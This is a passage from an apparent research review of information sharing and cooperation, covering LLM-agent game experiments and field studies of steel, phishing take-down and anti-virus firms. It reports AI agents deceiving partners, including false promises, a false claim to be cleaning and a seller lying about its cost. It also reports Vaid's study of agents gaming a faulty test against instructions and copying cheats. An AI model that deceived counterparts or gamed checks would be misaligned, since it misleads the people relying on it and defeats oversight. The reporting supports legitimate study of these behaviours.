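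*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested groups of four LLM agents in a stag hunt and in a game where players contribute to a common pot. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | What the figures measure | Without messages | With messages |
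|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, four different models | Choices to hunt the stag | 0% | 96.7% |
| Stag hunt, two pairs of related models | Choices to hunt the stag | 52.2% | 100% |
| Common pot, multiplied by 1.6 | Share of tokens contributed | 48% | 71% |
| Common pot, multiplied by 4 | Share of tokens contributed | 55% | 100% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, neutral agents | Return to cooperation after both defected | 9% | 22% |
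| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, benevolent agents | Intended cooperation | 28% | 33% |

In the stag hunt, each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if an agent thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the other three will too. If it judges them separately, it needs to be about 67 per cent sure of each, since 0.67³ is about 0.3. Without messages, groups of four different models never took the risk. When each agent could broadcast a single word beforehand, they took it almost every time. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, behaved the same way.

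The theory of cheap talk predicts this result for a stag hunt. Cooperation is harder in the common pot game, because agents have an incentive to break their promises to contribute. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and can put any number into the pot, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally among the four agents. At a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one it puts in. Agents can also punish each other by paying one token to destroy three of another agent's tokens.

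Messages raised contributions at this multiplier, yet average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Higher contributions alone make the group richer, so the drop must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. At a multiplier of 4, a contributor gets back each token it puts in, so an agent gains nothing by breaking a promise. In that case every agent contributed everything, and earnings rose slightly.

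### When one agent lies

Agents can also use the same one-word messages to lie. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, repeated the stag hunt with a saboteur that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted a hare. Without the saboteur, all four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. With it, they never all did, but the rules guarantee that result because a single hare hunter makes the stag hunt fail.

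The other three agents trusted the messages and hunted the stag 98 per cent of the time in the opening round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent by the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually stopped hunting the stag permanently after one betrayal. Qwen and Llama models usually kept trying, and one Qwen agent that had seen four failed hunts took the repeated promises as a sign of growing trust. The models that gave up earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted.

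A saboteur that hunted a hare only half the time was harder to deal with. The share of other agents hunting the stag fell more slowly, from 97 per cent at the start to 48 per cent at the end. The whole group succeeded in 12 per cent of rounds. The saboteur earned 11 per cent more than the others, because its promises kept some of them hunting the stag.

Cooperation also collapsed without a saboteur when the experimenters told agents that they could see only some of the messages. When each agent knew it was seeing only its two neighbours' messages, the group succeeded in 5 per cent of rounds. When the experimenters hid the same messages without telling the agents, the group succeeded in every round. El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agents' suspicions about what they could not see. However, the experimenters' instructions may have caused these suspicions, because they also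 asked agents who knew about the restriction to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate.

### How a message repairs a breakdown

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agents believed the game had a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round. If there were no accidents, two players who cooperated until the other defected would expect 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points each. A player who defected from the start would expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or about 7.3 in total. Repetition again turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so promises might work.

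The experimenters made trust difficult by reversing each action with a probability of 10 per cent. Even if two agents always try to cooperate, at least one will defect by accident in 19 per cent of rounds, and neither agent can tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. If both copy the other's last move and A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A cooperates, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and so on. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. If another accident makes both defect in the same round, they keep copying each other's defection, and each gets 1 point per round until another accident.

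In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to see how its partner would react. The two then retaliated in different rounds, and from about round 20 both defected until the end. In a matching game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One admitted to defecting but added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept it up after that. The message worked because it let them return to cooperation in the same round. An agent that returns alone risks getting nothing, since its partner may still be reacting to an earlier defection.

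Across all the games, messages more than doubled the rate at which neutral agents returned to cooperation after both had defected, but only to 22 per cent. Agents instructed to care about the other's payoff as much as their own still intended to cooperate only a third of the time. These improvements are small compared with those in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. But the two sets of results are hard to compare closely, because every agent in the prisoner's dilemma ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that is much weaker than current ones.

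Messages helped agents cooperate only when they were honest. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while agents whose instructions allowed them to deceive broke 84 per cent. In pairs, deception brought little lasting gain because the victim could defect too. Deceivers gained much more in a four-player game about a shared orchard, where agents could either harvest apples for themselves or do cleaning that earned them nothing directly but kept the apples growing for everyone. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 apples per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning. The others could see from the record that this was false, but they had no way to stop it from harvesting, and if they stopped cleaning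 they would lose their own apples too.

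## Experiments on what AI agents do when they know more about one another

The agents in the previous section mostly decided for themselves what to tell one another, and some withheld information even when they had nothing to lose by sharing it. In most of the experiments here, researchers made that decision, either by putting facts about other agents into an agent's instructions or by giving agents a record of what the others had done. Such experiments can show whether an agent is better off once others know more about it, which bears on the first claim, and whether well-informed agents cooperate more, which bears on the second. Because researchers control the information, these experiments cannot show whether agents would share it on their own.

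### Finding gains and capturing them

People have begun to let AI agents bargain for them. In a week-long trial at Anthropic in December 2025, Claude agents closed 186 deals, worth more than $4,000 in total, for about seventy people. A bargaining agent needs to know how much its client would pay or accept. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the other side also knows this.

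The experiments tested ten models in three kinds of market, with every agent told to get as much as it could for itself. In the trading game, two copies of a model swap units of two goods, X and Y. Both can see who holds what, and each agent mostly holds the good that the other prefers. With the least information, an agent knows only what each good is worth to itself. With coarse information, it also knows which good the other agent prefers. With full information, it knows exactly what each good is worth to the other agent.

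In one of the study's markets, agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, while agent B holds one of X and two of Y. A values a unit of X at 45 and a unit of Y at 55. B values X at 95 and Y at 5. If A gives B one X in exchange for one Y, A gains 55 − 45 = 10 and B gains 95 − 5 = 90.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 | 50% |
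| Two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 | 100% |
| One X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 | 75% |

In a market of this size, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped one for one when they had the least information and two for two when they had coarse information. With full information, A gave one X for two Y.

Coarse information was enough to find the best trade. Once A knows that B prefers X, and B knows that A prefers Y, both can tell that they should swap as much as possible. But A cannot tell whether B would give up two Y for one X, because B gains from that only if an X is worth more to it than two Y. A can work this out if it knows B's exact values. With the values above, asking for two Y for each X more than triples A's gain, but it cuts B's gain by more than half and the total by a quarter.

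Erdogan and colleagues therefore distinguish finding gains from capturing them. An agent finds gains when it spots a trade that makes the pair better off, and captures them when it secures a larger share for itself. To separate the two, they compare the final deal with the best offer any agent made during the negotiation. Better information can improve the best offer and still leave the agents with a worse deal.

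| Market and model | Coarse information (% of maximum gain) | Full information (% of maximum gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

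In the trading game, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the gains with coarse information, so exact values could only help them capture a larger share of those gains. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more left to find. Results from harder markets support this reading. With ten goods instead of two, a ranking is no longer enough to identify the best trade, and full information raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information in the simple markets, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum.

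For the first claim, the effect on each side matters more than the effect on the total. In markets where B had more scope to demand better terms, full information led GPT-6 Sol's agents to make more counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total. The number of these rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5 per cent, so a client in A's position would have been unwise to agree to mutual disclosure. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, however, full information raised both agents' average gains in every group of markets, so both clients would have done well to agree to it.

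### Prices that block a deal

In the auctions, the agents have almost no gains left to find. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, and a program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Coarse information reveals the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, and full information reveals the exact figures.

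If an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40, a buyer who knows the cost may bid 50, and a seller who knows the value may ask for 70. They then fail to trade and lose a possible gain of 40. This happened often with full information. The program's pairings could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains for every model, so nearly all the losses came from bids that were lower than the asking price. Full information lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. It also lowered them in all six combinations of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

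In a smaller set of auctions with four models, the researchers gave exact figures to only one side. Sellers' share of the gains fell when only buyers had the figures and rose when only sellers had them. An agent that volunteers its client's exact limit can therefore expect to lose some of the client's gain to the other side, which counts against the first claim for private preferences.

Knowing the other side's limit helps an agent only if it can act on that knowledge. In the shortest version of a bargaining game between one buyer and one seller, one agent made a single offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When GPT-5.1 played the seller, full information raised its average share of the gain from 68.8 to 97.3 per cent if it made the offer, but lowered it from 27.4 to 0.4 per cent if it received the offer.

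Longer conversations made the split more even for several models, but not for Grok 4.7. With six messages, full information raised Grok's agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent, but the agreements became much more lopsided. Its agents had made more even offers earlier in the conversations but did not settle on them.

Secrecy can also do harm, because it lets agents lie about what they would accept. In one of the negotiations where agents had the least information, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller privately calculated that this would earn it a profit of 2.6, but replied that 25 was below its cost. The seller also refused the buyer's final offer of 26, so neither earned anything.

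When the gap between value and cost was this narrow, which makes a workable price hard to find, full information helped every pair of different models in the six-message game. Every pair that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full information when the gap was large, which leaves more to compete for.

Agents can get some of the benefit of disclosure without exposing a client's limit. In the bargaining game, agents given coarse information learned only whether any price would benefit both sides. Another option is a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents' exact values to a third copy of the model, told it to maximise the total gain, and let each agent accept or reject its proposal. The total gain came close to the maximum, although full information had lowered it when the same agents bargained directly. The go-between in Goltsman and Pavlov's model of rival firms also made private reports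 useful without passing them on. But the mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment had a different goal from the agents, so keeping the figures private does not fully explain its success.

All these agents ran at low reasoning effort, and the experimenters guaranteed that every disclosed figure was true. The error margins reflect differences between markets, not variation between runs of the same model, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

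### Copying what others do

Agents can also learn what others have done. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports 1,080 episodes in which ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, played one of six games for 20 rounds. The agents could not send messages. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added between 0 and 90 one-way links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its earnings. With 90 links, every agent could see every other agent's actions.

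The table gives the group's total result, counting later rounds slightly less than earlier ones. The units differ between games. In the guessing game, the figure is negative because it measures distance from the target.

| Game | What each agent decides | No links | 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether to take a known reward or pay to try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing | A number, so that the group's numbers add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
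| Stag hunt | Whether to hunt a stag, which needs all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Common pot | How many of 20 tokens to contribute | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Common pot with a threshold | The same, but the pot pays nothing until it reaches a set size | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

More links helped or made no clear difference in the discovery, guessing and stag hunt games, where an agent's own interests mostly match the group's, but tended to hurt in the other three games, where the two conflict.

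The common pot is the clearest case. Each token contributed is worth five to the group but only half a token to the agent that contributes it. The group's result would be about 2,570 if nobody contributed and about 12,830 if everybody contributed everything. The measured results therefore imply that agents contributed roughly 66 per cent of their tokens when they could not see one another and 29 per cent when they could see everybody.

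Ilami and Heydari attribute the decline to imitation. They tested this by relating the change in an agent's action to the previous actions of the agents it could see, controlling for its own last action and the last actions of the agents it couldn't see. In the common pot game, when the agents it could see had contributed ten tokens more on average, an agent's next contribution was about 3.8 tokens higher. The actions of agents it couldn't see made almost no difference. Imitation mainly spread low contributions in these groups, though it could in principle have spread generous ones.

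In the bar game, agents moved away from the choices of the peers they could see, which makes sense when the goal is to avoid a crowd. More links between agents still led to worse results, probably because agents that see the same crowd react in the same way at the same time.

Who could see whom also mattered when the agents' interests conflicted. With the number of links held at 40, the group did worst in all three of these games when it was arranged as two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. It did 13 to 33 per cent worse than in the best arrangement, where a few agents had many connections. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each cluster settled into their own bad habit, with little influence from outside.

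These results are tentative. The agents were copies of one small model, far weaker than the agents that companies now deploy, and each condition had only 12 runs. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in trial runs until information could make a difference. The test of the pattern across games gave *p* = 0.05, the lowest value possible with so few games. Six games can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in 20.

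### A cheat in the shared record

Larger models can also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat by exploiting a flaw in how their work is graded. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

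Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of one another's work. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44 per cent).

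Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record and compared agents that were otherwise in the same position. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

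The cheat may have spread because agents took its acceptance as permission, or because they learned from it how to pass a test that honest code always failed. The evidence suggests both mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.

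It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new work. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, with no labels showing what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

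Agents could also share a warning. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. One chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to two. Warnings worked better before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After that, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

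These experiments count against a simple version of the second claim. Open access to one another's work made most models less likely to follow a common rule, and only warnings had the opposite effect. However, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. An honest agent also had no way to pass the test, whereas a company that follows a safety standard can usually still sell its product.

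### Records of past conduct

Knowledge of what others have done can support cooperation if agents use it to decide whom to help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a game in which agents meet in pairs, and one of them can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. They then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the helper, and a selfish agent has no reason to help.

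The researchers then let the agent on the receiving end broadcast a message to everyone about how its partner had behaved. Helping can now benefit the helper, because an agent that refuses may get no help from its next partner. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible if the weight agents put on the next round is at least *c*/*b* and there is no known last round. The threshold is the same as for the repeated exchange in the first section when *h* is zero, but here a third party returns the help. The proof does not guarantee that agents will cooperate, because it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse.

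In practice, the models usually helped when they could gossip. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and GPT-4o mini, which helped most often, did so 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, every model helped at least 60 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's V3.1 reasoning model always helped. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly did not help even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

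The system also worked despite some dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that praised each other, slandered everyone else and never helped. With most models, these two ended up with less than the ordinary agents, which checked the gossip against their own experience.

Of these experiments, this one supports the second claim most strongly, because agents became willing to help strangers once information about how agents had behaved could spread. It does not test the first claim, because the agents lost nothing by sending gossip and gave away no knowledge that a rival could use against them.

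Records of conduct were much less effective in another comparison. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, under several arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile. On the scale below, 0 per cent is the result when everybody defects and 100 per cent when everybody cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
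| None | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past games and those of its earlier partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its own past games only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let act for them | 70% |
| A binding contract with payments between players | 80% |

Seeing a record of a new partner's conduct helped agents cooperate, but far less than a lasting relationship or a binding commitment did. More detailed records worked less well. Agents usually punished a bad record, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, which removes much of the reason to build a good reputation.

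Several differences could explain why gossip did better. Zhu and colleagues' agents put a weight of 0.99 on the next round, while the games in *CoopEval* had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Gossip also included a judgement, such as praise or criticism, whereas Tewolde and colleagues supplied only a list of moves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which digit meant good behaviour. Several models still did worse even when they had been told.

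Experiments with simpler agents that learn by trial and error also give mixed results. Wu and Silva (2026) found in *Gossip Agents* that such agents always ended up defecting in a prisoner's dilemma when they had no reputations, but cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds when they did. However, the training added each agent's reputation directly to its reward, whereas a company benefits from a good reputation only if others treat it better as a result. The agents also could not lie about one another.

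Knowing a partner's identity can reduce cooperation when agents know little else about it. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), learning agents chose their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When agents could see a partner's identity but only its last move, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of games, significantly less often than when partners were anonymous. Agents that tended to defect could identify those that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, and revealing identities no longer made a clear difference.

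## Field studies of industries in which rivals shared information

Companies in some industries have traded knowledge with competitors for decades, with far more at stake than a student or an AI agent has in an experiment. Studies of these industries show how rivals behave when they can choose their partners, build reputations and stop dealing with each other. The studies provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments do, because companies decide whether to share, and those that share may already have been doing better. Most of this evidence concerns the first claim, that sharing benefits the party that shares. Few researchers asked what else the companies later did together.

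### Steel engineers who helped competitors

Minimills melt scrap steel in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore. In the 1980s about 40 American companies ran them. High transport costs had once kept the mills in separate regional markets, but by then many competed directly.

*Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with managers at eleven of these companies: the four largest, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other managers had described as unusual. At every company except Quanex, managers said that their engineers routinely gave proprietary know-how to engineers at other firms, sometimes direct rivals.

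Engineers traded know-how informally. An engineer with a production problem would phone someone at another mill, often someone he had met at a conference. The engineer who took the call helped if the answer was not vital to his own company and the caller seemed likely to know something useful in future. Some companies trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept accounts, but engineers who had received help felt obliged to return it, and managers were clear that they were trading know-how, not giving it away. Chaparral, one of the largest companies, closed its plant to visitors from firms that would not open theirs.

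Engineers were not supposed to share anything that gave their company a real advantage. One company had found a way to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and for several years this earned it an extra $140 a ton, about half the cost of producing a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981. The company lost the advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

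Quanex did not trade information or allow plant visits. Its managers said they had nothing to learn from the minimills, although some of the other companies disagreed. The managers also said their real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

The historian Robert Allen found an older case in which firms seem to have given information away rather than traded it. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England built taller furnaces and ran them hotter to save fuel, and they published the new designs. Allen could not fully explain why they would help future competitors. Von Hippel suspects that they published only information that had already lost its value and traded the rest in private, which written records would not show.

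### Why the trade held together

Von Hippel treats the exchange as a prisoner's dilemma between two companies that each have one piece of know-how the other lacks. A company earns *R* from a piece of know-how that both companies have, and an extra Δ*R* from its own piece while the other company lacks it. The table gives one company's total earnings.

| | The other company trades | The other company withholds |
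|---|---|---|
| This company trades | 2*R* | *R* |
| This company withholds | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

Withholding always earns a company an extra Δ*R* in a single round, but both companies are better off if both trade than if both withhold, provided *R* is larger than Δ*R*. This is the repeated exchange from the first section with *b* = *R*, *k* = Δ*R* and *h* = 0, so the trade can last only if each company puts a weight of at least Δ*R*/*R* on the next round. Von Hippel concludes that trading usually pays in the long run whenever *R* is larger than Δ*R*. That is a little too strong when the two are close, because the weight required is then close to 1.

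Most of what the engineers traded probably had a low Δ*R*, because a competent engineer could have worked it out with some time and money. Von Hippel gives the example of a factory that made waferboard, a material similar to plywood. Its machine kept jamming, and competitors explained how to prevent this by controlling the moisture in the wood. The factory could have kept clearing the machine by hand or found the answer itself, so the competitors gave up very little.

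Aerospace engineers provide the best evidence for the model. They told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract. A rival then had too little time to solve the problem on its own, so Δ*R* was temporarily high. After the government awarded the contract, the engineers resumed sharing the same know-how. This comparison is more convincing than one between different companies, because the people and the knowledge stayed the same and only the value of secrecy changed. It also counts against a strong version of the second claim, since years of helping one another did not make the engineers any less guarded when a contract was at stake.

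Von Hippel found that trading was common and that managers thought it worthwhile, but he did not compare the companies' results, so his evidence does not show whether trading made them more profitable. He could check who had invented a well-known process by asking several companies, but he had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they had traded.

### Whether the trades served the company

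An engineer might give away a company's secrets to please a friend or impress a future employer. *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) tested this by surveying technical managers at American minimills and specialty steel companies. Of the 294 who gave usable answers, 83 per cent had provided information to someone at another steel company in the year before the survey.

Half of the questionnaires were about the last time the manager had given a colleague at another company the information they wanted, and the other half were about the last time the manager had refused. Managers described 119 requests they had granted and 85 they had refused. Another 43 managers who received the refusal questionnaire had not refused anyone that year.

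Comparing the two groups of requests showed what made managers more likely to help:

- They expected that helping would make the other person more willing to help them later. This was the strongest predictor.
- The person asking, and that person's company, had a lot of technical knowledge.
- The two companies did not compete closely.
- The information was easy to get elsewhere.
- The information was not very important to the manager's own company.

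Friendship had no measurable effect on whether managers granted a request, although it may have influenced whom people felt able to ask. About 29 per cent of the requests managers granted came from companies that sold similar products to the same customers. Schrader argues that helping a competitor often did the giver little harm. Steel prices did not closely follow production costs, so a competitor that learned how to save money would usually keep the savings as profit, but one that learned how to make better steel could take customers away.

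These choices fit the first claim, with the condition that managers expected something in return. They also suggest how an industry can enforce exchanges without contracts. News of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly among the companies, so a manager who refused to return a favour risked several relationships. A company that received information was also not supposed to pass it to a third company. It could only say who had the information, so the original owner could still decide whether to trade.

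Evidence that trading information raised profits is much weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, managers whose companies traded information rated their company's economic success at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.7 at companies that did not. But the correlation between trading and rated success was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The managers were also rating their own employers, and even those at non-trading companies gave an average rating above the midpoint of 4, although the scale was supposed to compare each company with the industry average.

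A company's success could easily have led to its information trading, rather than resulted from it. Managers preferred to help people from technically advanced companies, so a successful company would have found it easier to join the exchange. Schrader shows convincingly that managers traded information in ways they believed served their company's interest, but not that the companies earned more as a result.

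Neither study asked whether companies that traded information became more likely to agree on other matters. Schrader found that the longer two managers had known each other, the less they expected a single favour to change the other's willingness to help. Trust may have built up over time, or long-standing partners may have been the ones who had never let each other down. Several managers also said that companies had become more willing to trade information after foreign producers and other newcomers entered the market. These common competitors gave them a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to past exchanges.

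### Phishing sites that stayed up too long

The steel companies traded know-how, but companies that fight phishing went years without sharing their threat information with one another. Phishing is a fraud in which criminals send emails that link to a copy of a bank's website, where victims enter their passwords. Banks hire take-down companies to find these copies and persuade their hosts to remove them.

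*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) estimated the harm this secrecy caused. Two large take-down companies, called A and B in the paper, gave the researchers lists of the phishing sites they knew about. The researchers added lists from other sources and tracked how long each site stayed up. They could then see which sites a company had missed, including sites that impersonated its own clients.

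The table gives results for the last three months of 2007.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites impersonating the company's clients | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Sites the company never learned of | 31% | 5% |
| Sites that others found first | 31% | 4% |
| Average lifetime if only the company knew of the site | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average lifetime if only others knew of it | 112 hours | 43 hours |

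Clayton summarised the overall result in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. Phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them did not know about them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. The researchers estimated that the lack of sharing between these two companies put an extra $326 million a year at risk. This figure is rough because it assumes that every phishing site catches 8.5 victims a day and that each victim loses $572, which comes to about $4,900 for each extra day a site stays up.

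Because the companies did not share, the study could not directly measure the effect of sharing. It compares sites that a company knew about with sites it didn't, and these may have differed in other ways. The researchers also started timing a site only when it appeared on one of their lists. Half of the sites known only to A were already gone by then, so the true difference is probably smaller than the one in the table.

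One gang put fake pages for up to 25 banks on each of its web domains, so removing a domain protected all of those banks. A and B tracked the domains constantly but worked to remove them only when the gang was impersonating their own clients. Domains lasted 41 hours on average if they appeared on days when the gang was attacking clients of both companies, and 141 hours if it was attacking clients of neither. Much of the second group dates from December, when holidays may have slowed everyone down, but a gap of 100 hours is hard to explain without the two companies' efforts. The companies evidently had information that would have helped other defenders and did not share it.

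### Who would have gained from sharing

Sharing would have helped A's client banks far more than B's. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”*, estimated that it would have cut the money at risk over six months from $276 million to $113 million for A's clients, but only from $32 million to $28.5 million for B's. B already had a nearly complete list of the sites that impersonated its clients, partly because many of those clients were small banks that criminals seldom attacked. B therefore had little to learn from sharing and could have lost its advantage, like the firm with more data in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model.

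These figures overstate even A's gain, because they measure what the banks and their customers stood to lose. In the first section's terms, very little of this harm counts towards a take-down company's *h*. A company that shared its list would have protected a competitor's clients and made the competitor's service look better. The researchers therefore urged the banks, which were paying both companies, to insist on sharing.

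The take-down companies agreed that sharing would speed up removals, but did not want to share without compensation. Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that finding phishing sites takes costly technology and expert staff. He argued that if the best companies had to give their results to weaker competitors, they would move their money and people into other products, and banks would have only the weaker companies to choose from.

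Moore responded in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* (Light Blue Touchpaper) by proposing a members-only club. Companies would send their lists to a trusted third party, which would pass the combined list to all members and record who had found each site first. If B found 100 sites impersonating A's clients that A had missed, and A found 200 impersonating B's clients that B had missed, B would owe A a finder's fee for the difference of 100 sites. The fees would pay companies for looking and make free-riding expensive.

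A company could have cheated by claiming that it had found a site independently just after seeing it on the shared list. Moore suggested adding a few invented addresses to catch companies that did this. A reader pointed out that a dishonest company could also set up phishing sites itself and collect the fee for finding them. Another commenter, from the anti-phishing company PhishLabs, said that take-down companies get much of their data from internet providers, under contracts that often forbid them to share it.

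Harvard Magazine later reported that Moore had tried and failed to persuade take-down companies to share information. Evidence that secrecy caused harm did not convince them, because most of the harm fell on other people.

Some sharing did begin when one criminal group became a serious problem for everybody. According to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*, security companies and the firms that Avalanche was impersonating met in Seattle in October 2009 and began to share data they had kept private. Whenever one of them saw a new Avalanche domain, several would press its registrar to shut it down. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher who took part, said that fake sites came down much faster than before. There was no comparison group, and the companies changed their methods at the same time as they began sharing. They also cooperated only against the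 group whose domains they were reporting, so the case offers the second claim little support.

### Why anti-virus companies shared

Anti-virus companies faced a similar choice but eventually decided to share. At first they kept the viruses they found to themselves and advertised how many their products could detect. Computer magazines ran comparative tests, but the results depended on which company had supplied the viruses, so the companies began to share some of them. They have exchanged samples routinely since the early 1990s, and by 2007 competitors considered it very bad manners to refuse.

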